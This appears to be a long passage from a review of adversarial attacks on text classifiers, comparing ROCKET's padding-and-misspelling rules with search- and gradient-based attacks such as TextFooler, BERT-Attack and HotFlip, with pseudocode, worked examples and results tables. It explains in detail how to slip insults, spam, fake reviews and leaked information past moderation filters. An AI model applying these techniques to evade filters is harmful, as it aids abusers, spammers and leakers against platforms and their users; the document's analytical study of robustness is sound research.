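Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes that word-level attacks make. They ran nine such attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, on classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. They then selected 3,168 samples of at most 50 words from more than 25,000 successful adversarial samples. The 378 participants came from university networks, social media and a paid survey platform, and 136 were native or bilingual English speakers.

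Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each review as positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered reviews, were told how many words had been changed in each, and had to pick out that many. Finally, they compared those four with the originals.

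| | Altered reviews | Unaltered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose the correct label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Participants suspected a computer had altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Participants found 45% of the changed words in the reviews they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many to look for. They chose the correct label only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, for reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to suggest new words. They chose it 86% of the time for TextFooler, close to the rate for unaltered reviews, but still suspected 62% of its texts.

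Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that participants mislabelled 28% of the altered reviews. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the confusion the attacks caused. The suspicion figures probably overstate how much a casual reader would notice. Participants knew that a program might have replaced some words, and half the reviews in the first part were altered. Many of the texts were also heavily edited. About a third of the TextFooler reviews in the first part were in the highest band, with up to 40% of their words changed. In Jin and colleagues' own test on short film reviews, TextFooler changed an average of 17% of the words when it attacked BERT.

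Even with these reservations, the results are a problem for attacks meant to go unnoticed. They also support Chen and colleagues' decision to treat validity and small edits as separate goals. Participants were more suspicious of reviews with more changed words, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no effect on how often participants chose the correct label.

The study can't show whether rule-based attacks do better with readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks, which they say people spot easily, and they tested reviews, not insults or scams. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they argue that an attack on a system people use should produce natural text. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker and the system.

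### Which goals matter to which attacker?

All attackers need to get past the classifier, but their other goals differ. The leaker in the table tries to send confidential information past an employer's filter. The entries are inferences from the arguments above, not measurements of attackers' behaviour.

| Attacker | What has to survive | Does the text need to look natural? | What do failed attempts cost? |
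|---|---|---|---|
| Abuser | The insult | Hardly, if the target understands it | Possibly a ban, though a new account may be easy to open |
| Spammer | The offer and a working link or contact | Somewhat for advertising, and much more for phishing | Little per message, but repeated failures can expose the campaign |
| Fake reviewer | The praise or criticism, and its credibility | Yes, because shoppers must believe it and moderators must leave it up | Possibly the account and its older reviews |
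| Leaker | Exact names, figures and other facts | Not to a recipient who expects the message, but yes if the employer checks outgoing mail | Potentially a great deal, since one blocked message could start an investigation |

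## How does a rule-based attack work?

Chen and colleagues designed ROCKET ("real-world attack based on heuristic rules") to imitate people who want to get a forbidden message past a filter but know nothing about language processing. It adds harmless words to the message and then misspells randomly chosen words until the classifier accepts the result.

### The six rules

ROCKET has five rules for misspelling a word and one for adding text. The misspellings of "foolish" are Chen and colleagues' own examples.

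| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Insert a space | foo lish |
| 2. Insert a character | foo^lish |
| 3. Delete a character | foolih |
| 4. Swap two neighbouring characters | fooilsh |
| 5. Substitute a character | foo1ish |
| 6. Add distractor words | "foolish" stays as it is, and words such as "peace" follow the message |

Chen and colleagues collected candidate rules from real users' evasions, senior practitioners' experience, research papers, reports on adversarial competitions and their own intuition. They kept rules that were common, required little computation and were easy to apply without outside resources. They don't say which rule came from which source or which candidates they rejected, so it is hard to judge how closely the six rules match attackers' habits. For example, they don't identify any swaps in their five Chinese posts. One of the research papers they drew on introduced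 HotFlip, a gradient-based attack that replaces characters. ROCKET can make the same kind of edit but chooses it at random.

### The search loop

ROCKET adds the distractor words once, at the start. It then lists the message's content words (those left after removing very common words such as "that" and "the") and misspells them in random batches. It never misspells the distractors.

```
text  = distractor words + message + distractor words
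words = content words of the original message
query the classifier with text
while the verdict is "reject" and words is not empty:
    batch = random sample from words
    repeat until the verdict is "pass" or the limit is reached:
        apply a random rule from 1 to 5 to each word in batch
        query the classifier with text
    remove batch from words
the attack succeeds if the last verdict is "pass"
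```

ROCKET uses the classifier's answers only to determine when to stop. Because the answers don't affect which word it edits next or how, ROCKET counts as rule-based even though it can send many queries. Chen and colleagues don't specify some details, such as whether an unsuccessful edit stays in the text. The pseudocode assumes it does.

### A run by hand

Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a weight, averages the weights in a message, and rejects the message if the average is 0.25 or more. It gives "idiot" a weight of 2.4, "stop" 0.4, "posting" 0.2 and "peace" −0.2. Every other word, including any the classifier doesn't recognize, has a weight of 0. The weights in "That idiot should stop posting." add up to 3.0 over five words, so the message scores 0.60 and the classifier rejects it.

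ROCKET adds three copies of "peace" and lists the content words "idiot", "stop" and "posting". To keep the run short, each batch contains one word and gets one edit. ROCKET randomly draws "posting" with the swap rule first, then "idiot" with the space rule.

| Query | Text | Total weight | Words | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That idiot should stop posting. peace peace peace | 2.4 | 8 | 0.30 | Reject |
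| 2 | That idiot should stop psoting. peace peace peace | 2.2 | 8 | 0.28 | Reject |
| 3 | That id iot should stop psoting. peace peace peace | −0.2 | 9 | −0.02 | Pass |

The attack takes three queries, or four if the attacker first checks that the classifier rejects the original. Most of the changes were unnecessary, since "That id iot should stop posting." scores 0.10 with one split word, no padding and no other typo. ROCKET stops at the first success and never tries undoing an edit, so a successful result doesn't show which of the changes fooled the classifier.

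### Why broken words fool a classifier

In the toy classifier, splitting "idiot" removes its weight because neither "id" nor "iot" is on the list. BERT, which Chen and colleagues attacked in their experiments, has no list of word weights, but a typo can make its tokenizer split a word into smaller pieces, as with "doctro". The tokenizer takes the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with what remains. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "communicates", which splits sensibly into "communicate" and "s". "Natuee", a misspelling of "nature", splits into "nat", "ue" and "e", so BERT no longer receives the token for "nature".

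Misspellings can still lower accuracy when the tokenizer keeps words whole. *Noisy Text Data* replaced BERT's tokenizer with one that splits text only at spaces, so every misspelled word became the same "unknown" token. Accuracy dropped significantly with errors in 5–10% of the text.

The damage a typo does depends heavily on which word it changes. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of BERT that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It used gradients to find the words with the most and least influence on the model's output.

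| Typos per sentence | Accuracy, most influential words | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

ROCKET chooses words at random, so the middle column is the closest match. Even this column may overstate what a single ROCKET edit achieves, because the program in *Adv-BERT* could try several typos of a word and use the one that did the most harm. But making more edits can make up for choosing words at random. With ten typos, random choice did more damage than targeting influential words, because the targeted attack kept returning to words it had already misspelled.

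Sun and colleagues also found that, of the types of typo they compared, inserting a character did the least damage and hitting the wrong key did the most. Insertions do less partly because they can leave familiar pieces in place. For example, "robustnesss" splits into "robust", "ness" and "s". If the same is true of toxicity detection, ROCKET's substitutions may do more damage than its insertions, but Chen and colleagues give no results for individual rules.

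People cope with such typos much better. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds to look for typos in each of 100 sentences. When each sentence had one typo, in its most influential word, they noticed only about 16 of the 100 typos on average. That suggests a quick reader can read the intended word without noticing the error, though the test didn't measure whether people understood the sentence.

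Some classifiers are less fragile. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes tests from 2007 on simpler classifiers that treat a text as an unordered collection of words. Errors in up to 40% of the words reduced their accuracy less than the researchers had expected. But the errors were random, and the texts were news stories and newsgroup posts, which usually contain many words that reveal their topic. A short insult may have only one word that marks it as an insult, and an attacker who can guess that word needs only one typo to disguise it.

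### Why harmless padding fools a classifier

The toy classifier is vulnerable to padding because it averages word weights. "That idiot should stop posting." has a total weight of 3.0 however much text follows it, but each added word increases the number the classifier divides by. The table shows the score when the attacker adds words without changing the original message.

| Words added | Score if the words have a weight of 0 | Score if the words are all "peace" |
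|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 180 | 0.02 | −0.18 |

Neutral words dilute the evidence, and it takes eight of them to bring the score below 0.25. Four copies of "peace" are enough, because that word also counts as evidence that the message is harmless. The difference matters more at stricter thresholds. If the classifier rejected every message with a score above 0, 16 copies of "peace" would still get the insult through, but no number of neutral words would.

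BERT is much more complicated than this, but it also averages. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that combines information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, with weights that add up to 1. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a small transformer that has to focus on the first symbol of a string. The weight on that symbol is

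eᶜ / (eᶜ + n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens and c sets how strongly the transformer favours the first symbol. Suppose eᶜ is 20, so that the important token counts 20 times as much as any other. In a text of 5 tokens it gets 20/24 of the attention, or 83%. In a text of 185 tokens it gets 20/204, or 10%, and the other 90% goes to the padding.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves more generally that replacing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output of a standard transformer by at most a constant divided by n, so any single token can have less effect in a longer text.

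This explains how padding could work on a transformer, but it doesn't prove that 180 words are enough to fool BERT. The constant depends on the model and may be large. Chiang and Cholak found that their transformers kept giving the right answer on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, though with less and less confidence. They also found that layer normalization, a rescaling step that BERT uses too, can restore the confidence. Dilution alone, like the neutral words in the toy example, weakens the evidence without reversing it. To change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, the padding probably also has to resemble harmless text. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), which describes a newer attack, provides some evidence of this. It reports that toxic texts move closer to harmless ones in a model's internal representation as the share of harmless words rises.

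### The good-word attack on spam filters

Spammers were using both of ROCKET's tricks long before BERT. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described how spammers broke up words such as "Viagra" with spaces and punctuation, and added words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek called the second trick a "good word attack" and measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter.

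They tested two kinds of filter. The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, calculates

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the result is above a threshold. The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds its own weight. For example, a word that appears in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail adds log(1/4), or about −1.4, which makes the message look more legitimate. The other filter, called maximum entropy, also adds up word weights but learns them in a different way, by adjusting them together to separate the two classes. Because both filters add and don't average, neutral words have no effect on them, and the attacker needs words with negative weights.

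Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to each blocked message to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The table gives the number of words, with the number of test queries in brackets. Where they tried several sources of words, it shows the best result for each filter.

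| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the spam easier to catch | Makes the spam easier to catch |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing the filter | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
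| Best good words found by testing the filter | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random words backfired because spammers had already used so many of them that an unusual word was itself a sign of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) summed up the results by saying that random or common words were ineffective against naive Bayes. That summary fits the first two rows but leaves out the third, where the attacker compares ordinary English with a public archive of spam and still sends no queries.

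The figures of 112 and 149 make the attack look somewhat easier than it is, however, because they come from different sources of ordinary English. The best source for one filter was the worst for the other. With words from Reuters news articles, the attacker needed 112 additions against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. With words from USENET, an early network of discussion groups, the attacker needed 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who didn't know which filter a recipient used couldn't be sure of choosing the better list.

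The attacks in the last two rows require access only to the filter's verdicts. The attacker starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, and changes one word at a time until the verdict flips. This gives two messages that differ by a single word, one that passes and one that the filter only just blocks. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked message. If the message now passes, the added word is a good one. The version that uses more queries also compares good words with spammy ones to find the good words with the largest weights.

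These two attacks are search-based, since the queries determine which words to use. But the spammer can reuse the resulting word list, so the average number of queries per message may be tiny. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

They also found that retraining the filter can undo the attack. When they added up to 100 words to each spam message, taken from the lists made by the search that used fewer queries, the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% less spam. After they retrained it on a sample that included such messages, it blocked about as much as it had originally, because the added words now appeared in enough spam that they no longer made a message look legitimate.

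Unlike this attack, ROCKET repeats a single word. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes an early precedent. The spam filter POPFile counted every occurrence of a word, so repeating one good word kept lowering the spam score. SpamBayes and DSPAM counted a word only once per message, so repeating it had no further effect. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) attacked hate speech detectors by removing the spaces from a message and appending "love" just once.

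### How much of ROCKET is padding?

Chen and colleagues introduce their attack, ROCKET, with the toaster example, in which "peace" appears three times. In their toxicity experiments, ROCKET appends the word 180 times, which adds 1,080 characters, counting a space for each copy. The average edit distance they report for successful attacks on HSOL, a dataset of offensive and ordinary tweets, is 1,083.42, so spelling changes account for only about three characters per text.

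The same subtraction is possible for the other datasets where they report an edit distance. It assumes one space per copy.

| Dataset | Padding | Characters of padding | Average edit distance | Share due to padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (toxicity) | 180 × "peace" | 1,080 | 1,083.4 | 99.7% |
| Jigsaw2018 (toxicity) | 180 × "peace" | 1,080 | 1,084.4 | 99.6% |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 20 × "any" | 80 | 85.8 | 93% |
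| CGFake (fake reviews) | 11 × "up" | 33 | 38.3 | 86% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 20 × "any" | 80 | 98.0 | 82% |
| Amazon-LB (fake reviews) | 11 × "up" | 33 | 82.9 | 40% |

Spelling changes make up most of the edits only on Amazon-LB. However, a few edits of one kind can have more effect than many of another. In the toy run, one inserted space had more effect than three copies of "peace". Chen and colleagues did not run ROCKET with padding alone or misspellings alone, so their results can't show how much each contributes.

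The padding also affects grammar and perplexity scores. On both toxicity datasets, ROCKET adds almost exactly 45 grammar errors per text, one for every four copies of "peace". Chen and colleagues were surprised that the altered texts still had lower perplexity than the originals, which normally indicates more fluent writing. They suggest that this is because language models have learned from a lot of informal text. A simpler explanation is that after a few dozen copies of "peace", the next one is very easy to predict.

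Such long padding is unrealistic for Twitter. The average HSOL text has about 14 words, and ROCKET makes it almost 14 times as long, too long for the 280 characters of an ordinary tweet. ROCKET may succeed partly because a text of nearly 200 words is so unlike the short tweets the classifier was trained on. On longer texts, some of the padding may have had no effect. Chen and colleagues cut every text to its first 480 words, which usually make more than the 512 tokens that BERT can process. If they added the padding after the cut, BERT would not have processed the copies at the end of a long news article.

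*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much of the same team, tests the two tricks separately. The researchers generated at least 100 variants of each text at several levels of alteration and had RoBERTa classify them. Its accuracy on unaltered Wikipedia comments, both toxic and ordinary, was 90.9%. The table shows its average accuracy over all the variants and the share of comments for which it labelled every variant correctly.

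| Change | Average accuracy | Every variant correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random typos, lowest level | 89.3% | 54.6% |
| Random typos, highest level | 55.4% | 10.8% |
| Appended irrelevant text, lowest level | 90.8% | 88.9% |
| Appended irrelevant text, highest level | 82.8% | 39.0% |

Typos and added irrelevant text can each work alone, particularly for an attacker who can try many variants. The numbers don't show which is stronger, because the levels for typos measure the share of characters changed, while those for added text measure the loss of similarity between sentence encodings. The irrelevant text also differed from ROCKET's, using phrases such as "True is not False" instead of a repeated friendly word.

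Padding may be preferable to typos even if typos are stronger. In the same work, annotators judged 94% of successful typo attacks valid when the edits amounted to 10% of the characters, but only 26% when they amounted to 30%. Padding leaves the message readable no matter how much is added, as long as the reader can find the message within it.

Padding is not hard to test on its own. *No offence, Bert -- I insult only humans!* (2023) added positive words one at a time to the unchanged sentence "I hate you", then checked the scores of 14 publicly available toxicity models. If nine words weren't enough, it kept adding more until the score fell below 0.5 or the text reached the model's maximum length. A similar experiment with "peace" on Advbench, and another with only rules 1 to 5, would show what each half of ROCKET contributes.

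### Does the attacker need any expertise?

Chen and colleagues present ROCKET as an attack that anyone could carry out without outside knowledge. This is true of the five spelling rules, which a person can apply by hand, but not of the distractor rule.

To find distractors, they gathered realistic data for each task and counted which words were relatively more common in texts with the label the attacker wants, such as "not spam". From these they picked words that wouldn't interfere with the message. The counting is simple, but it requires texts that are already labelled. Lowd and Meek used public sources. They assumed that an ordinary spammer would have trouble getting legitimate email, so they substituted news and other English text.

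An attacker without data would have to guess, and some of ROCKET's distractors are easier to guess than others. Many people would think of adding "peace" to an insult. For spam, ROCKET adds 10 copies of ">" before the message and 30 after it. Email programs put this symbol in front of quoted replies, so a person who knows email well might think of it. For news, ROCKET uses "reuters", because newspaper names often appear at the start or end of an article. For sensitive information, it uses "any", because Chen and colleagues noticed that texts classified as non-sensitive often ended in adverbs. Someone leaking a document would probably not think of that word without studying labelled examples.

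The attacker also has to find out how many copies to use. Chen and colleagues say that they set the words, the counts and the other parameters "according to the attack performance" and to how well the message survived, so they must have tried different settings on a classifier before the final experiments. The average number of queries they report covers only the attack itself. Someone starting from nothing on a real forum would have to make extra posts to discover that 180 copies work better than 3, and each rejected attempt would risk a ban. But as with Lowd and Meek's word lists, the attacker has to do this only once and can then pass the settings on to people with no expertise.

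## How do search-based and gradient-based attacks work?

Search-based and gradient-based attacks, unlike ROCKET, choose which word to change and what to replace it with. Using gradients makes this choice much faster but requires a copy of the model.

### The steps most attacks share

Most of these attacks work through a text one word at a time:

1. Rank the words by how much each one affects the classifier's score.
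2. Take the next word in the ranking and propose replacements for it.
3. Discard replacements that break a constraint, such as a ban on replacing a noun with a verb.
4. Submit the text with each remaining replacement and keep the one that lowers the score most.
5. Stop if the verdict has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The toy classifier from the ROCKET run averages word weights and rejects a message if the average is 0.25 or more. "That idiot should stop posting." scores 0.60. An attacker who can see the scores ranks the words by replacing each one in turn with a placeholder with weight 0.

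| Word replaced | New score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| That | 0.60 | 0 |
| idiot | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| should | 0.60 | 0 |
| stop | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| posting | 0.56 | 0.04 |

"Idiot" ranks first by a wide margin. Suppose a thesaurus offers "moron", "fool" and "dunce", and the classifier gives them weights of 2.6, 1.8 and 0.5. The sentences with these substitutes score 0.64, 0.48 and 0.22, so "That dunce should stop posting." passes. The attack used nine queries: one for the original, five for the ranking and three for the candidates. ROCKET needed only three, but it left a split word, a typo and three copies of "peace" in the text.

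Computer scientists call this a greedy search, because it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead. Roth and colleagues note that a greedy search can fail even when a different combination of changes would have worked. They also warn against comparing the success rates of attacks with different constraints, since looser constraints make success easier and the resulting text worse.

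### Where the replacement words come from

Three of the five attacks that Chen and colleagues compared with ROCKET follow these steps closely and differ mainly in where they get their replacements.

TextFooler uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In ordinary word vectors, "fast" and "slow" are close together because they appear in similar contexts. TextFooler therefore uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues rank words by deleting each one and measuring

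I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w),

where F_y is the classifier's score for the correct label y. If deleting the word changes the verdict, they add the rise in the score for the new label. For each important word, TextFooler then takes up to 50 of the nearest words and discards those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence encoding too much. If several candidates change the verdict, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, even if another candidate lowers the score further.

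PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A word's saliency is the fall in score when the attacker replaces it with an unknown token, as in the table above. PWWS finds the most damaging synonym for every word before it changes anything. It then ranks the words by the damage their best synonym does, weighted by saliency, so an important word with no useful synonym ranks lower. WordNet's synonym lists don't account for the surrounding sentence, which is why PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer".

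*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tries to solve this problem with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. It uses one copy of BERT to produce words that fit the context and attacks another copy trained as a classifier. The original word stays visible to the first copy because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model might just as well predict "dog". A single run of the language model produces candidates for every position, and it requires no queries to the classifier because the attacker runs the language model privately.

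A word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning: "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does. Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attack classifiers of positive and negative reviews, but not for other tasks.

They compared their attack with TextFooler on BERT classifiers. The success rates below follow from the accuracies they report before and after the attacks.

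| Texts | Average words | BERT-Attack: success | Queries | Words changed | TextFooler: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 43 | 89% | 213 | 15.4% | 87% | 357 | 22.0% |
| Business reviews | 157 | 95% | 273 | 4.1% | 93% | 743 | 12.8% |
| Film reviews | 215 | 87% | 454 | 4.4% | 85% | 1,134 | 6.1% |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 84% | 1,558 | 1.1% | 80% | 4,403 | 11.7% |

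BERT-Attack succeeds only slightly more often, but it needs far fewer queries and, on most of these texts, far fewer changes.

### Searching with a swarm

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) introduced SememePSO, which chooses word substitutions using particle swarm optimization instead of changing one word at a time in order of importance. The substitutes come from a new source, sememes, which are the smallest units of meaning that linguists use to describe words. Two words can replace each other if they are described by the same sememes.

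Particle swarm optimization was designed for numerical problems, where a "particle" is a point that moves through space in search of the best position. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) explains that, for text, a position is a complete altered version of the text and each dimension is one word. The attack keeps many versions at once. In each round, every version copies some words from the best version it has been so far and from the best version found by any of them, which moves it closer to both. The attack also makes random changes to add variety.

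This can find pairs of changes that work only together, which a greedy search may miss. However, every version needs a new query in every round. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison that found the method good at finding solutions but inefficient with queries.

### DeepWordBug and the blurred line between rules and search

The fifth attack, DeepWordBug, only misspells words, so it needs no source of synonyms. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it swaps, substitutes, deletes and inserts letters. ROCKET makes nearly the same edits.

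Unlike rule-based attacks, DeepWordBug uses the classifier's scores to decide which words to misspell. Gao and colleagues propose several ways to rank the words. One measures how much the score changes when an unknown token replaces the word. Another measures how much the score changes when the word is added to the text before it. In "That idiot should stop posting.", the importance of "idiot" is the score of "That idiot" minus the score of "That". A third uses the text after the word, comparing "idiot should stop posting." with "should stop posting." The attack can also combine the last two measures to account for context on both sides of the word.

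DeepWordBug reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a neural network that reads whole words and 48% for one that reads single characters. The word-based network was probably more vulnerable because a single typo can turn a word into an "unknown" token.

Chen and colleagues say that ROCKET differs from methods such as DeepWordBug mainly because it is easy to carry out. This distinction is weak for DeepWordBug, because a patient person could do its word ranking by hand on any service that shows scores. DeepWordBug counts as search-based because it uses the classifier's answers to choose which words to change, but its edits are rule-based. Chen and colleagues ran all five attacks with access only to the classifier's decisions, so DeepWordBug lacked most of the information that makes it different from random misspelling.

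### Following the gradient

A gradient-based attack doesn't need to test each word separately. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced the best-known method, which originally changed single characters to attack character-level classifiers. *OutFlip* (2021) describes the version for words.

The attack aims to increase the model's loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Think of each position in the text as having a row of switches, one for every word in the vocabulary, with only the switch for the current word turned on. Replacing word a with word b at position i turns one switch off and another on. If L is the loss and x_ia is the switch for word a at position i, the estimated change in the loss is

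ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_ib − ∂L/∂x_ia.

Each derivative measures how quickly the loss would change if the attacker could turn that switch gradually. HotFlip picks the replacement with the largest estimated increase in loss. OutFlip's version also requires the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original.

In the toy classifier, the derivative of the score for each switch is the word's weight divided by the number of words. Replacing "idiot" with "dunce" should therefore change the score by 0.5/5 − 2.4/5, or −0.38, taking it from 0.60 to 0.22. This matches the score that the search found by testing, because the toy classifier is linear. For a neural network, which is nonlinear, the formula gives only a first-order estimate, which can be badly wrong because replacing a word is a large change. According to Roth and colleagues, some attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist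 replacements and then test each one directly.

Gradient-based attacks are fast because one forward run of the model and one backward run to calculate the derivatives are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. A tweet of 14 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 give about 420,000 possible replacements. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes how HotFlip can then use beam search to find several changes that work well together. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partly altered texts at each step, while greedy search keeps only one.

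The backward run needs the model's parameters, so an attacker who can only submit texts can't do it. Such an attacker can instead measure the effect of each word directly. Gao and colleagues present their ranking by unknown tokens as a replacement for the derivatives they can't calculate. The attacker can also train a substitute model and use its gradients. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who query the victim repeatedly and use the answers to build a replica. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) criticises this approach because it takes substantial resources and relies on adversarial samples transferring between models with different designs.

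HotFlip argues that full access to a classifier exposes much larger weaknesses than an outsider's guesses would, and that a fast attack makes it practical to defend the classifier by training it on adversarial samples.

### How many queries does a search need?

Suppose a text has n words, and a greedy attack tries k replacements for each of m words. It uses one query for the original text, n queries to rank the words and k queries for each word it tries to replace. The total is

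Q = 1 + n + mk.

If the attack tries to replace a fixed share p of the words, then m = pn and Q = 1 + n(1 + pk), so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Trying every combination would take far more queries. With 50 possible replacements for each of 14 words, there are 51¹⁴ combinations, or about 8 × 10²³.

If an attack tries 50 replacements for each of two words in a 14-word tweet, the formula gives 1 + 14 + 2 × 50 = 115 queries. If it tries 50 replacements for each of 11.7% of the words in an 885-word news article, the formula gives about 6,060. The table compares the formula with Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler against BERT, with k set to 50 and m to the average number of words changed.

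| Texts | Words | Words changed | Queries predicted | Queries reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 3.3 | 188 | 166 |
| News summaries | 43 | 9.5 | 517 | 357 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 21.1 | 1,209 | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 13.1 | 872 | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 103.5 | 6,063 | 4,403 |

The prediction is usually too high because TextFooler's constraints leave fewer than 50 candidates for many words. It is too low for the long film reviews, probably because TextFooler also uses queries on words where no candidate helps, and those words don't count as changed.

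The formula also explains why DeepWordBug needs few queries. It makes one edit to each chosen word without comparing alternatives, so k is about 1. Changing two words of the tweet takes 17 queries, mostly for the ranking. PWWS needs many more because it tests the synonyms of every word before changing any of them.

Even the ranking can take too many queries on a live platform. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) estimate in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that social networks let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day. At 100 posts a day, ranking the words of the 885-word article would take almost nine days. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who has a substitute model or can test the same classifier through a developer service.

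### What if the attacker sees only the verdict?

With decision-only access, an attacker loses most of the information used to rank words and choose replacements. For example, the toy classifier rejects the message "That idiot is a moron." with a score of 1.00. Removing either insult would roughly halve the score, but the verdict would still be "reject", just as it would after removing "That", so all the words look equally unimportant. *TextDecepter* (2020), an early attack designed for this setting, describes finding the important words as the main difficulty.

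Maheshwary and colleagues get around the problem by working backwards. They first make a text that passes, even if it is clumsy, and then repair it while checking that it still passes. In symbols, they look for the altered text X* that solves

maximize S(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X),

where F is the victim classifier's verdict and S is the similarity between the two texts. The attacker calculates S with a sentence encoder of their own. That gives the search a score to improve without any help from the victim.

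The attack has three stages. First, it replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the classifier's decision changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. Suppose this turns the forum message into "That dunce should halt posting", which scores 0.14 on the toy classifier and passes. Next, it puts original words back, starting with those that most increase the message's similarity to the original. It puts back "stop" but not "idiot", which would make the classifier reject the message again, so the message becomes "That dunce should stop posting."

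The last stage is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The attack creates a population of altered texts that all get past the classifier, and combines pairs of them by choosing each word at random from one text or the other. It also tries to improve individual words by restoring the original or testing other synonyms. Texts more similar to the original are more likely to become parents of the next generation. This continues for up to 100 rounds.

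Maheshwary and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer changed words than earlier attacks, despite the restricted access. But the method can't start unless random synonyms get the text past the classifier, and every synonym it tests in the last stage requires another query. Most of this work brings the text closer to the original. An attacker who doesn't mind clumsy wording could stop after the first stage, which resembles ROCKET but uses synonyms instead of typos.

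*OASIS* (2026) is a recent attack of this kind. Its predecessors include TextHoaxer, which works within a fixed query budget.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, reduce queries per text by running the search on a substitute model. They submit 50 texts to the victim and record the labels it returns. They sort the texts and labels into three broad groups, train the substitute to predict the group, and attack it by replacing words with synonyms. The attack pushes each text towards the group furthest from it in meaning, because a text that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the victim's. Finally, they submit the best altered version, or the best five, to the victim.

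They tested the attack on OpenAI's general-purpose language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, instructed to label tweets by emotion and film reviews by sentiment. These success rates are averages for the two models.

| Queries per text | Tweets (six emotions) | Film reviews (five levels of sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Up to five | 69.4% | 69.4% |

The query counts leave out the 50 texts used to train the substitute, though an attacker with many messages to send can reuse the substitute for all of them. A bigger problem for moderation is that any change of label counts as a success. Changing a review's label from "very negative" to "negative" is much easier than getting an insult labeled harmless, and it would not help an abuser.

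*Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes even less access. Its attacker gets no answers from the victim model, trains a substitute on different data, and has one attempt with one altered sentence. Someone on a platform that gives no clear verdict is in a similar position.

### BeamAttack and the cost of near-certain success

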